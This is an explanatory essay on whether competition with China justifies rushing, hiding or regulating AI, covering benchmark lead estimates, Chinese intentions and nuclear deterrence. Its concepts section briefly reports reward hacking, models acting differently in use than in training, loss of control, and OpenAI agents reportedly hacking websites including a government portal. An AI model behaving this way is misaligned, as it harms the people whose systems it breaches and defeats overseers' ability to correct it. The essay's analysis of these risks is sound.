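# Does competition with China justify rushing, hiding or heavily regulating AI development?

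## The argument from competition with China and the responses it is used to support

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2024, many American politicians, officials and company executives have described them as opponents in an AI race, in which each side speeds up its AI development because it fears falling behind the other. They conclude that the United States must build faster, guard its work more closely, or change how it regulates AI. Critics reply that such a race would endanger both countries, and several of them doubt that China is racing. People now also cite competition with China in arguments about state laws, copyright, power stations, chip exports and international agreements.

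### Basic concepts

Developers train a large AI model by running vast amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. The total calculation this takes is called the training compute. For at least a decade, more compute and data have steadily improved performance, which is why both governments care so much about chips and electricity. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date.

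Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights secret and sell access to the model over the internet. A competitor can still train its own model on the answers that such a model gives, a shortcut called distillation. Chinese developers can therefore gain American AI capability by importing chips, copying weights or training on purchased answers, and a policy that blocks one of these routes may leave the others open.

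Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI systems that can do AI research would help build successors that are even better at it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this possible "intelligence explosion" and the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy.

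Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult partly because developers train a system by rewarding desired behaviour, but the reward is only a stand-in for the goal, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers also see what a system does without knowing why, so one that behaves well in training may behave differently in use. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues goals they did not intend. Much smaller failures have already happened. A report by the news agency AFP in Hürriyet Daily News (2026) described how OpenAI's agents (AI tools that carry out tasks online) hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal.

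In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state feel less safe and respond in kind. Two governments can end up in an arms race this way even if neither wanted one.

### The argument in steps

Advocates rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Put in order, its steps are these:

1. The United States and China are racing to build the most advanced AI.
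2. The country that comes first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. A Chinese victory would be worse than the dangers that haste brings.
4. The United States must therefore change course, by speeding up, by keeping its work secret or by changing its rules.

The word "advantage" can refer to two claims. The modest claim is that the leader gets richer, sets technical standards and fields a better army. The strong claim is that the leader gains a decisive advantage, a lead in capability large enough to let one state dominate the others, including nuclear powers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strong claim in 2024, writing that states with superintelligence would hold "complete dominance" over those without it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as the clearest advocate of racing, but also observes that the modest claim prevailed in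 most of American politics at the time. The difference matters for policy because a country can seek a broad technological lead over China without trying to reach superintelligence first.

Even for someone who fears a Chinese victory more than an AI disaster, the case for haste depends on how much it changes the odds of each. Suppose that hurrying cuts the chance of a Chinese victory by two percentage points and raises the chance of a disaster by five. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if a Chinese victory would be more than two and a half times as bad as the disaster, a claim few people could defend if the disaster is human extinction. If the two numbers were swapped, the case for haste would be much stronger. Nobody knows the true figures. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who cannot bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit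 risk of losing control.

Aschenbrenner's answer to this was that moving fast now allows more caution later, because a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it for safety work at the critical moment, whereas a country level with its rival cannot. This is probably the best answer available to his side. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan works only if China stands by while the United States builds superintelligence, and if Washington then uses its lead for safety. They see little sign that the present administration would do so.

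### Who has made the argument

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, made the most ambitious official version of the argument in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The USCC listed two specific actions, neither of which concerns safety. Congress would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", which secures national priority for an order. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

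The USCC defines AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This is much more demanding than the usual definition, and most researchers would call such systems superintelligence. The USCC reasoned that the United States should race because whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power in its favour. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover on AGI. The USCC's premise is about technology in general, and it does not show that AGI in particular rewards the first country to build it and shuts out the next.

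The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by stating that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It describes a broader prize than AGI, saying that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan proposes faster permits for data centres, more electricity, fewer regulations and the sale of American systems to allies. It also says the present bottleneck is slow adoption by large, established organisations, not a shortage of models. If that is right, much of the race is about how well a country uses AI, and releasing the next frontier model a few months sooner would do little to win it.

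At the Plan's launch, President Donald Trump applied the argument to copyright. He said that AI companies cannot pay for every book and article their models learn from, and that "China's not doing it". Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues note in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that the Plan itself does not directly address copyright. Opponents of almost any rule that costs an American company money could similarly argue that it helps China.

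Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026, amid calls for a slowdown in AI development, Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. Later that month he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety audits, which he has described as "self-policing". On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in the Chinese city of Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of "SI", his administration's loose term for advanced AI in general. According to Hürriyet Daily News, he also said that the technology had "some bad elements" and that governments had to manage them carefully. He objects to binding rules, especially international ones, but does not deny that there are risks.

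Company executives use the argument too. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His commercial interest in accelerating American innovation does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from outside the industry.

### One set of premises, several policies

Zuckerberg's phrase also shows why the same premises can support both fewer rules and more rules, since a country can widen its lead by speeding up its own work or by slowing its rival's. The Trump administration has tried to do both. At home it rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and in the Plan the White House told federal agencies to consider a state's AI laws when they award money, though it said it did not want to interfere with "prudent" state laws. Abroad it promised stricter enforcement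 of export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or access to models to other countries. CM Trade Law (2025), a law-firm publication, summarised the aim as denying foreign adversaries the most advanced chips. The USCC had earlier recommended both approaches, with the AGI programme as its first recommendation and stronger export controls as its fourth.

Secrecy is part of the effort to hold the follower back. *America's AI Action Plan* directs defence, homeland security and commerce officials to help AI developers protect their work against hackers and disloyal employees, and it calls for military and intelligence data centres that can resist attack by the most capable states. The Plan's official web summary includes a promise to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, but also support for open-weight models, which Chinese companies can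 download like anyone else. The White House did not resolve this tension. The administration encourages open models because American ones might become the world's standard. Both aims follow from the wish to win, and a government has to decide case by case which matters more.

The premises can even support heavier regulation at home. In December 2026 senators questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about a security risk that could have let more powerful chips reach China. Senator Elizabeth Warren concluded that Congress had to pass binding laws because technology executives cannot police themselves. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists other proposals before Congress, including federal safety standards, compulsory incident reporting, independent evaluation of frontier models and a permanent ban on superintelligence.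 A belief in competition with China therefore supports deregulation only when combined with a further belief about how regulation affects the lead.

### Why critics expect the responses to backfire

Katzke and Futerman, the main academic critics of building faster, accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage but argue that this premise counts against racing. For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to arrive in a sudden leap, or rivals would keep pace, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was complete, and a sudden leap is also when developers would be most likely to lose control. This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner. It has much less force against someone who wants a general lead in chips, products and standards, the goal the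 White House mostly states.

Rendall and colleagues add that the race may be partly an American creation. They argue that China's public statements and actions do not clearly show it trying to reach superintelligence first, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. But if the United States acts as though the race is on, China may feel compelled to join it, as in any security dilemma, and rushing would then create the competition used to justify it. Because AGI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety, a competitor that cuts corners may well build it first.

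The same critics worry that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder and gives the few people who control a powerful system great power at home, with no public say in how they use it. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that secrecy would work, since a superintelligence project would need so much infrastructure that a rival would probably notice it. They are arguing against a hidden national project. Protecting model weights from theft is a separate measure, and a company can do it while still publishing what it knows about a model's dangers.

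The critics of regulation come from the other side of the debate. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that onerous rules would favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology. The administration uses this warning because it fears that China would carry on regardless. Those who want more caution concede part of this. Rendall and colleagues accept that regulation can check a race to the bottom within one country but is hard to extend beyond its borders, where the least careful developer may determine the outcome for everyone. The USCC asked for more export controls but acknowledged that China has shown some ability to innovate around them.

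### The questions in order

Whether the argument holds depends first on whether China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence before the US or mainly trying to spread useful AI through its economy, and on how many months behind it is. A long American lead would leave time for work on safety. If China is mainly trying to spread useful AI, an American rush to AGI would respond to a threat that does not yet exist.

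The next question is how much coming first would be worth. A head start of a few months matters little if the follower soon catches up, but a great deal if it allows one state to disarm another. In that case, the follower has a motive to prevent it by sabotage or force. How much extra danger is worth accepting depends on the answer, and on how competition affects safety, both in theory and in the behaviour of companies so far.

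The choice among responses comes after that, and each response raises a different question. The case for speed depends on how much lead it would add and how much a deliberate slowdown would give up. The case for secrecy depends on which parts of AI work would help a rival if they leaked and which would make everyone safer if they were public. Domestic rules may or may not slow American companies enough to matter. Controls on chips and models might hold China back for long, or they might mostly push it to do without American suppliers. It is also uncertain whether the two governments could agree on limits that each could verify.

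## Checking whether there is a race and how large the lead is

Someone who says China is catching up in AI may mean that its best models are nearly as good as American ones, that its companies and citizens use AI more, or that its government is trying to build superintelligence first. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a country can be ahead on one and behind on another. In the Hoover Institution podcast *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics similarly distinguishes between races for frontier capability, to spread AI at home and to spread it abroad. The case for an American sprint to AGI depends most on the claim about superintelligence, which has the least public evidence.

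### Who has the best models

To measure the lead, testers give American and Chinese models the same benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. They then find which American model the best Chinese model now matches and check how long ago it came out.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. The strongest open models are Chinese, so this gap roughly matches the one between China and the United States. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, also released in April 2026, scored 159.4. The error ranges of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap.

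The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a larger gap. It tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success. If V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a chance of about 93 per cent.

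CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that the Chinese model, from June, was comparable to an OpenAI model from the previous December and, on cybersecurity alone, to an American model from February. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has put the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks at four to seven months, though it says its set-up probably slightly understates what those models can do. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI report of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, and reported that the general gap might grow to nine months.

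| Who measured | What they compared | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, on tests that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
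| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement about the size of the lead comes from who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of two months, while CAISI found a lag of eight. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can prepare for public tests, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. It regards this as normal across the industry rather than specific to China. It judges that GLM-5.3's published scores are real but that the model probably has a narrower range of abilities than its American rivals. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's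 because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, although it is an agency of one of the competing governments.

The size of the lead depends just as much on which skill is tested. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. K3 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 much weaker than the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best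 American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, which the best American models did in 20 cases on average. The assessment was small, and its overall cyber score for K3 rested on one benchmark. Even so, a model can match the best American one in user votes and still be far behind at long, difficult tasks.

A gap in percentages is even harder to interpret. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent in September, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent figure compares scores on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. Scores bunch together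 as models approach the top of a test, so a two-point difference can represent a week's work or a year's. In CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5, but it was 34 points behind on PortBench.

The size of the gap also depends on the date of the comparison, because each big release changes it. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that security experts were debating how quickly China was catching up, not whether it was. By late November, the leading Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the ranking firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's best. The firm had recently changed its method in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models, so their apparent decline overstates the real one, but Tom's Hardware also pointed to tighter limits on rented chips and on distillation.

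These figures cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company on either side may have something stronger that it has not released. They also measure past progress. Chinese developers whose model matches an American one from six months ago may need more than six months to reach today's American level, because they have fewer chips. For late 2026, the best-supported estimate is an American lead of roughly four to nine months in released models, and more on the hardest tasks. Claims that the gap has almost closed rest mainly on tests that the developers chose or that the best models have nearly mastered.

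### Who uses AI more

A common fear in Washington is that the United States builds better models but China uses AI more widely. Beijing has made adoption its priority. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for over 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and over 90 per cent by 2030. But these targets don't show how many factories or hospitals have benefited from AI. Chorzempa thinks China may be less far ahead in adoption than many people assume, and a November 2026 article in Foreign Affairs found the United States ahead.

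Price is the best evidence in China's favour. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. Bloomberg Intelligence reports that cheaper Chinese models are closing the gap with American ones in user numbers, and expects them to gain market share as their performance improves. It also describes a price war among the makers of more than 1,100 Chinese language models, in an industry that may not make a profit before 2030. Some of the most popular Chinese chatbots are free, so they add to China's user numbers but not to its revenue. Which country seems to be ahead can therefore depend on which of the two is measured.

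The use of AI in China is also easy to confuse with the use of Chinese AI. An American company that downloads Kimi and runs it on its own computers raises American adoption of AI and spreads a Chinese product. Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that a lead depends on the user and the task. For some users, who need a capable model that they can run without the developer's permission, the best choice may be Chinese. This gives China a commercial advantage that releasing a stronger closed model in America a few months earlier would not remove.

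### Whether China is trying to build superintelligence first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the superintelligence race "the most dangerous fiction", which is also the title of his 2026 book chapter. In April 2026 he and three co-authors followed it with *When the chips are down*, a study of how technology companies promoted the idea. One of the co-authors sets out its case in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. (Transformer's editor is another co-author.)

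Claims of an AI race with China date from 2017, when China's State Council alarmed American defence circles by publishing a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon found the alarm useful. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence officials and contractors made similar arguments for military AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

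Whether China is racing, however, depends on what China is doing, not on who gains from saying so.

The evidence that China is racing to build AGI comes mostly from companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap in which AI first learns from people, then acts for them and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. He described AGI as a beginning and superintelligence as the goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that his company aims to build AGI. Some of this is advertising, since Alibaba sells computing power to other companies, but American laboratories advertise in the same way and few people doubt that they mean it.

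The heads of Chinese laboratories are less confident about winning. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports remarks several of them made at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Justin Lin, who ran Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20 per cent. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, said that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and thought that China could catch up in three to five years. Executives who want chips or government money have some reason to sound worried. But their interest in overtaking OpenAI shows that China's laboratories care about the frontier as well as applications.

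By contrast, nothing on the public record resembles a Chinese state project to reach superintelligence first, and Rendall and colleagues read the evidence the same way. The government's AI Plus plan is for using AI throughout the economy. A national AI investment fund launched in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, which is serious industrial policy but only a fraction of what Alibaba alone promised. A secret project is possible. China's leaders could also adopt the companies' ambitions quickly if they came to believe in them, and they have more power over their companies than an American president has over his. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson recalls that several experts insisted for a long time that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is near and decisive, a judgement that needs regular checking.

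The Chinese government has shown no wish to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, but only as far as the democracies' lead over China would allow. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. A Fudan University scholar told the newspaper that AI governance should not become a way to lock in existing advantages. This refusal suggests that China may not stop if America does. But a country several months behind has good reason to reject a plan designed to keep it behind, so the refusal is weak evidence that China is sprinting to superintelligence.

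Later that month the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná accepts that the technological rivalry is real but warns, as Western critics do, that talk of a race can create one. Beijing has an interest in spreading this view because it would like Washington to relax its restrictions, but the security dilemma behind it does not depend on who describes it.

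Present evidence suggests that Chinese companies are trying to reach the AI frontier, while their government mainly wants AI to strengthen the economy and reduce dependence on foreign technology. The competition is intense, but that is a poor reason to assume that China is running a Manhattan Project for AI.

### How estimates of a rival have gone wrong

The original Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the country still had excellent physicists. In 1942 James Conant, one of the leaders of the American effort, thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. That same year, the German army decided that a bomb would come too late for the war. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building one. In April 1945 the mission reached the last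 German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction. The American project, which cost about $2 billion, continued after its original reason was gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned over this, but hardly anyone else did.

The "missile gap" was a similar mistake. In 1958 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians usually put the number of operational Soviet missiles at about four. The United States had more, and went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

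In both cases Americans estimated what the rival could do and assumed it was doing it. They have also underestimated a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. These cases don't justify assuming that a feared rival is always weaker than it looks, but they do suggest that a government should pay for good evidence before funding a crash programme, and be ready to change course when the evidence arrives.

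The evidence is better today than it was in the Cold War in one respect, because anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model, while outsiders could not test Soviet missiles. Yet the alarm often comes before the testing. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days of DeepSeek releasing a model in January 2025, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was repeating talk of AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Thompson found that people in the AI industry were similarly ready to skip the evidence. They often told him they were not experts on China, then defended a strategy that depended on what China would do.

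### Why China can look closer than it is

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, offers an explanation for this in an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk. She identifies six perceptions that lead Americans to believe China is winning or about to win. Three concern the inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its results (commercial success, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). In her view, people form these perceptions because they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and striking examples for typical ones.

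Some AI researchers have left American laboratories for Chinese ones, including Yao, who left OpenAI and now works for Tencent. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories offer roughly an eighth of the pay and far less computing power for experiments, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. These figures are good evidence against a mass return, but weaker evidence about the students who now train in China and never leave. Qian notes that people usually cite DeepSeek's success as proof that China can produce its own talent. Her stronger argument is that even a real brain drain would hardly change the frontier during a slowdown of limited length.

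China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity is of little use for AI without advanced chips. China's supposed advantage in data is also limited. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and the big Chinese platforms keep their data from outsiders and from one another, so laboratories in both countries train their models mostly on the same Western internet. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the first stage of training, which uses raw text, will fall from 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026, while the later stages, which need specialised data, will rise from 5 per cent to 55. China's industry for specialised data is young, and its laboratories still buy some of what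 they need.

The evidence on adoption gives reason to doubt that China is better than America at everything except the frontier. People who believe this, because of how they perceive commercial success, open models and adoption, worry that America must not lose the frontier as well.

Qian slightly overstates her case when she says that China is nowhere close to catching up in general capability. A lead of four to nine months is short for a government, even if it is long for an AI laboratory. But she has found a real gap in the American debate. In Washington, she heard several people argue for stricter export controls and measures against distillation, so that a larger lead would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows without stopping development. When she asked them how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a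 clear answer. Amodei says the lead should be "as large as possible".

Without a target for the lead, someone can always argue for getting further ahead first, because any lead could be larger. A useful target has to be based on what the lead is for. If a laboratory needs three months to test a dangerous model, a six-month lead is enough, provided that its rival does not speed up in the meantime. No lead would be long enough for a government that wants permanent superiority.

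## What coming first would be worth, and what the rival might do to prevent it

Advocates of an American sprint believe that a lead of four to nine months in superintelligence could bring a decisive advantage over every other state, whereas in most industries it would bring some extra sales. If they are right, coming first would be very valuable, but a rival who agreed would have good reason to stop the leader before it finished.

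### How a few months could become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument begins with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research build ever better successors. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected this process to lead from AGI to vastly superhuman AI in about a year. That AI would speed up every other field of science and technology, including weapons. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological superiority over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

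Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, illustrate the mechanism with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They write that even if this made AI progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. If an American laboratory reached this stage six months before a Chinese one, it would make five years' progress at the old pace before the Chinese laboratory got there. The Chinese laboratory would then work just as fast and remain six months behind. But the gap in capability would be as large as a five-year lead is today, and it would last until progress levelled off or China copied the results.

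Hendrycks and his co-authors describe two advantages that a state could gain from such a gap. The state could gain "subnuclear dominance", for example with a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure or with far better drones, while its rival's nuclear weapons still worked. Or it could gain a "strategic monopoly" by making those weapons useless. Only the monopoly is a decisive advantage over China, and Aschenbrenner believed it was possible. As the Institute for Law & AI describes his argument, superintelligent AI would use sensors to find an adversary's nuclear weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

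Dario Amodei of Anthropic built a political plan on a similar premise in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking tools from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until the remaining adversaries found it better to stop competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without an equal. Amodei thought even a temporary advantage would help, so his plan depends less than Aschenbrenner's on a sudden leap, but it does require the adversaries to accept a lasting position of weakness. Katzke and Futerman point out that such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to worry about their security.

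### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said the stakes of AI competition depend on whether nuclear deterrence survives it. If deterrence survives, even the most advanced state will have to limit what it demands of a major nuclear power, but otherwise one state could threaten and dominate all the others.

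A nuclear power deters attack because some of its weapons would survive a first strike. To take this ability away, the leader would have to find almost all of the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down almost all the missiles they fired. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads, so an attack that destroyed 99 per cent of them would leave at least six. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing a major city in it. An American president would therefore need great confidence in a weapon that nobody had ever used in war.

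In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He thinks countermeasures could defeat the proposed methods of disarming a nuclear power, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. The threatened country is assumed to lack superintelligence, but it could still build decoys, add launchers or send more submarines to sea, none of which requires advanced AI. Fearon also expects AGI to put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people and to weaken social cohesion, and coming first would not protect a country from either.

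Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence if, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. That is a fair warning against complacency, but not evidence that superintelligence could disarm China. The Institute for Law & AI is also unsure, and says that nuclear arsenals might prove quite resistant. Subnuclear dominance is more plausible because it does not require the leader to find every missile.

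### How long a lead would last

Even a weapon that works on paper has to be manufactured. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, changed military power, and concluded that a country is unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that robotics has progressed slowly compared with other AI. A laboratory that designs a superb drone in a week still needs factories to build a million of them. Aschenbrenner's supporters can answer that superintelligence would also design better factories, but building those factories would use up part of a six-month lead.

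Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, think advocates of racing misunderstand what a decisive advantage requires. Advocates tend to imagine a threshold above which a state can dominate everyone below it. But AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive. If so, a state whose AI has reached step 30 might dominate a rival at step 15, but not one at step 29. Being first would then give a state a decisive advantage only if it had a large lead.

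A rival can catch up overnight by stealing the weights of the leader's best model, provided that it has the skill to use and improve the model. Security specialists rate AI companies on a five-level scale, where level five means that a company can withstand a well-resourced state's highest-priority operations. In 2025 they generally put the leading companies at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a few months' work could raise them to four or five. Stealing the weights would not give the rival more chips, however. If it had fewer chips than the leader, it could run fewer copies of the same AI, so the leader could still have far more AIs working as researchers and engineers. The leader's advantage would then depend more on its computing power than on coming first.

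A follower can also catch up honestly. Each further improvement may take more computing power than the last, while the follower knows which methods worked and can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that this could change if AI kept finding more efficient ways to train AI. Each improvement would then make the next one easier, and the leader might pull away.

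Critics also object that even a sudden leap in AI might not give a state a decisive advantage. The state's leaders would have to control the AI that provided the advantage, and they are most likely to lose control during a sudden leap. A faster leap therefore increases the possible advantage but makes it less likely that any government would hold it.

### Where the argument for racing turns against itself

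Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would be decisive, and assume that governments understand this and act to survive. They derive three dangers from these assumptions.

The first is war. China might try to stop an American project before it was complete with a limited attack, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles and betting that the United States would not answer with a full nuclear strike. In one war game about a race to advanced AI, the players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

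Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of a Chinese attack. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either. Washington might hide its progress, though they doubt it could. Or China might prefer to keep competing because it believes it can still win, but then the race would have to be very close, leaving none of the spare months Aschenbrenner wanted for safety. China will keep pace if it can steal American results through spying, and has more reason to attack if it can't.

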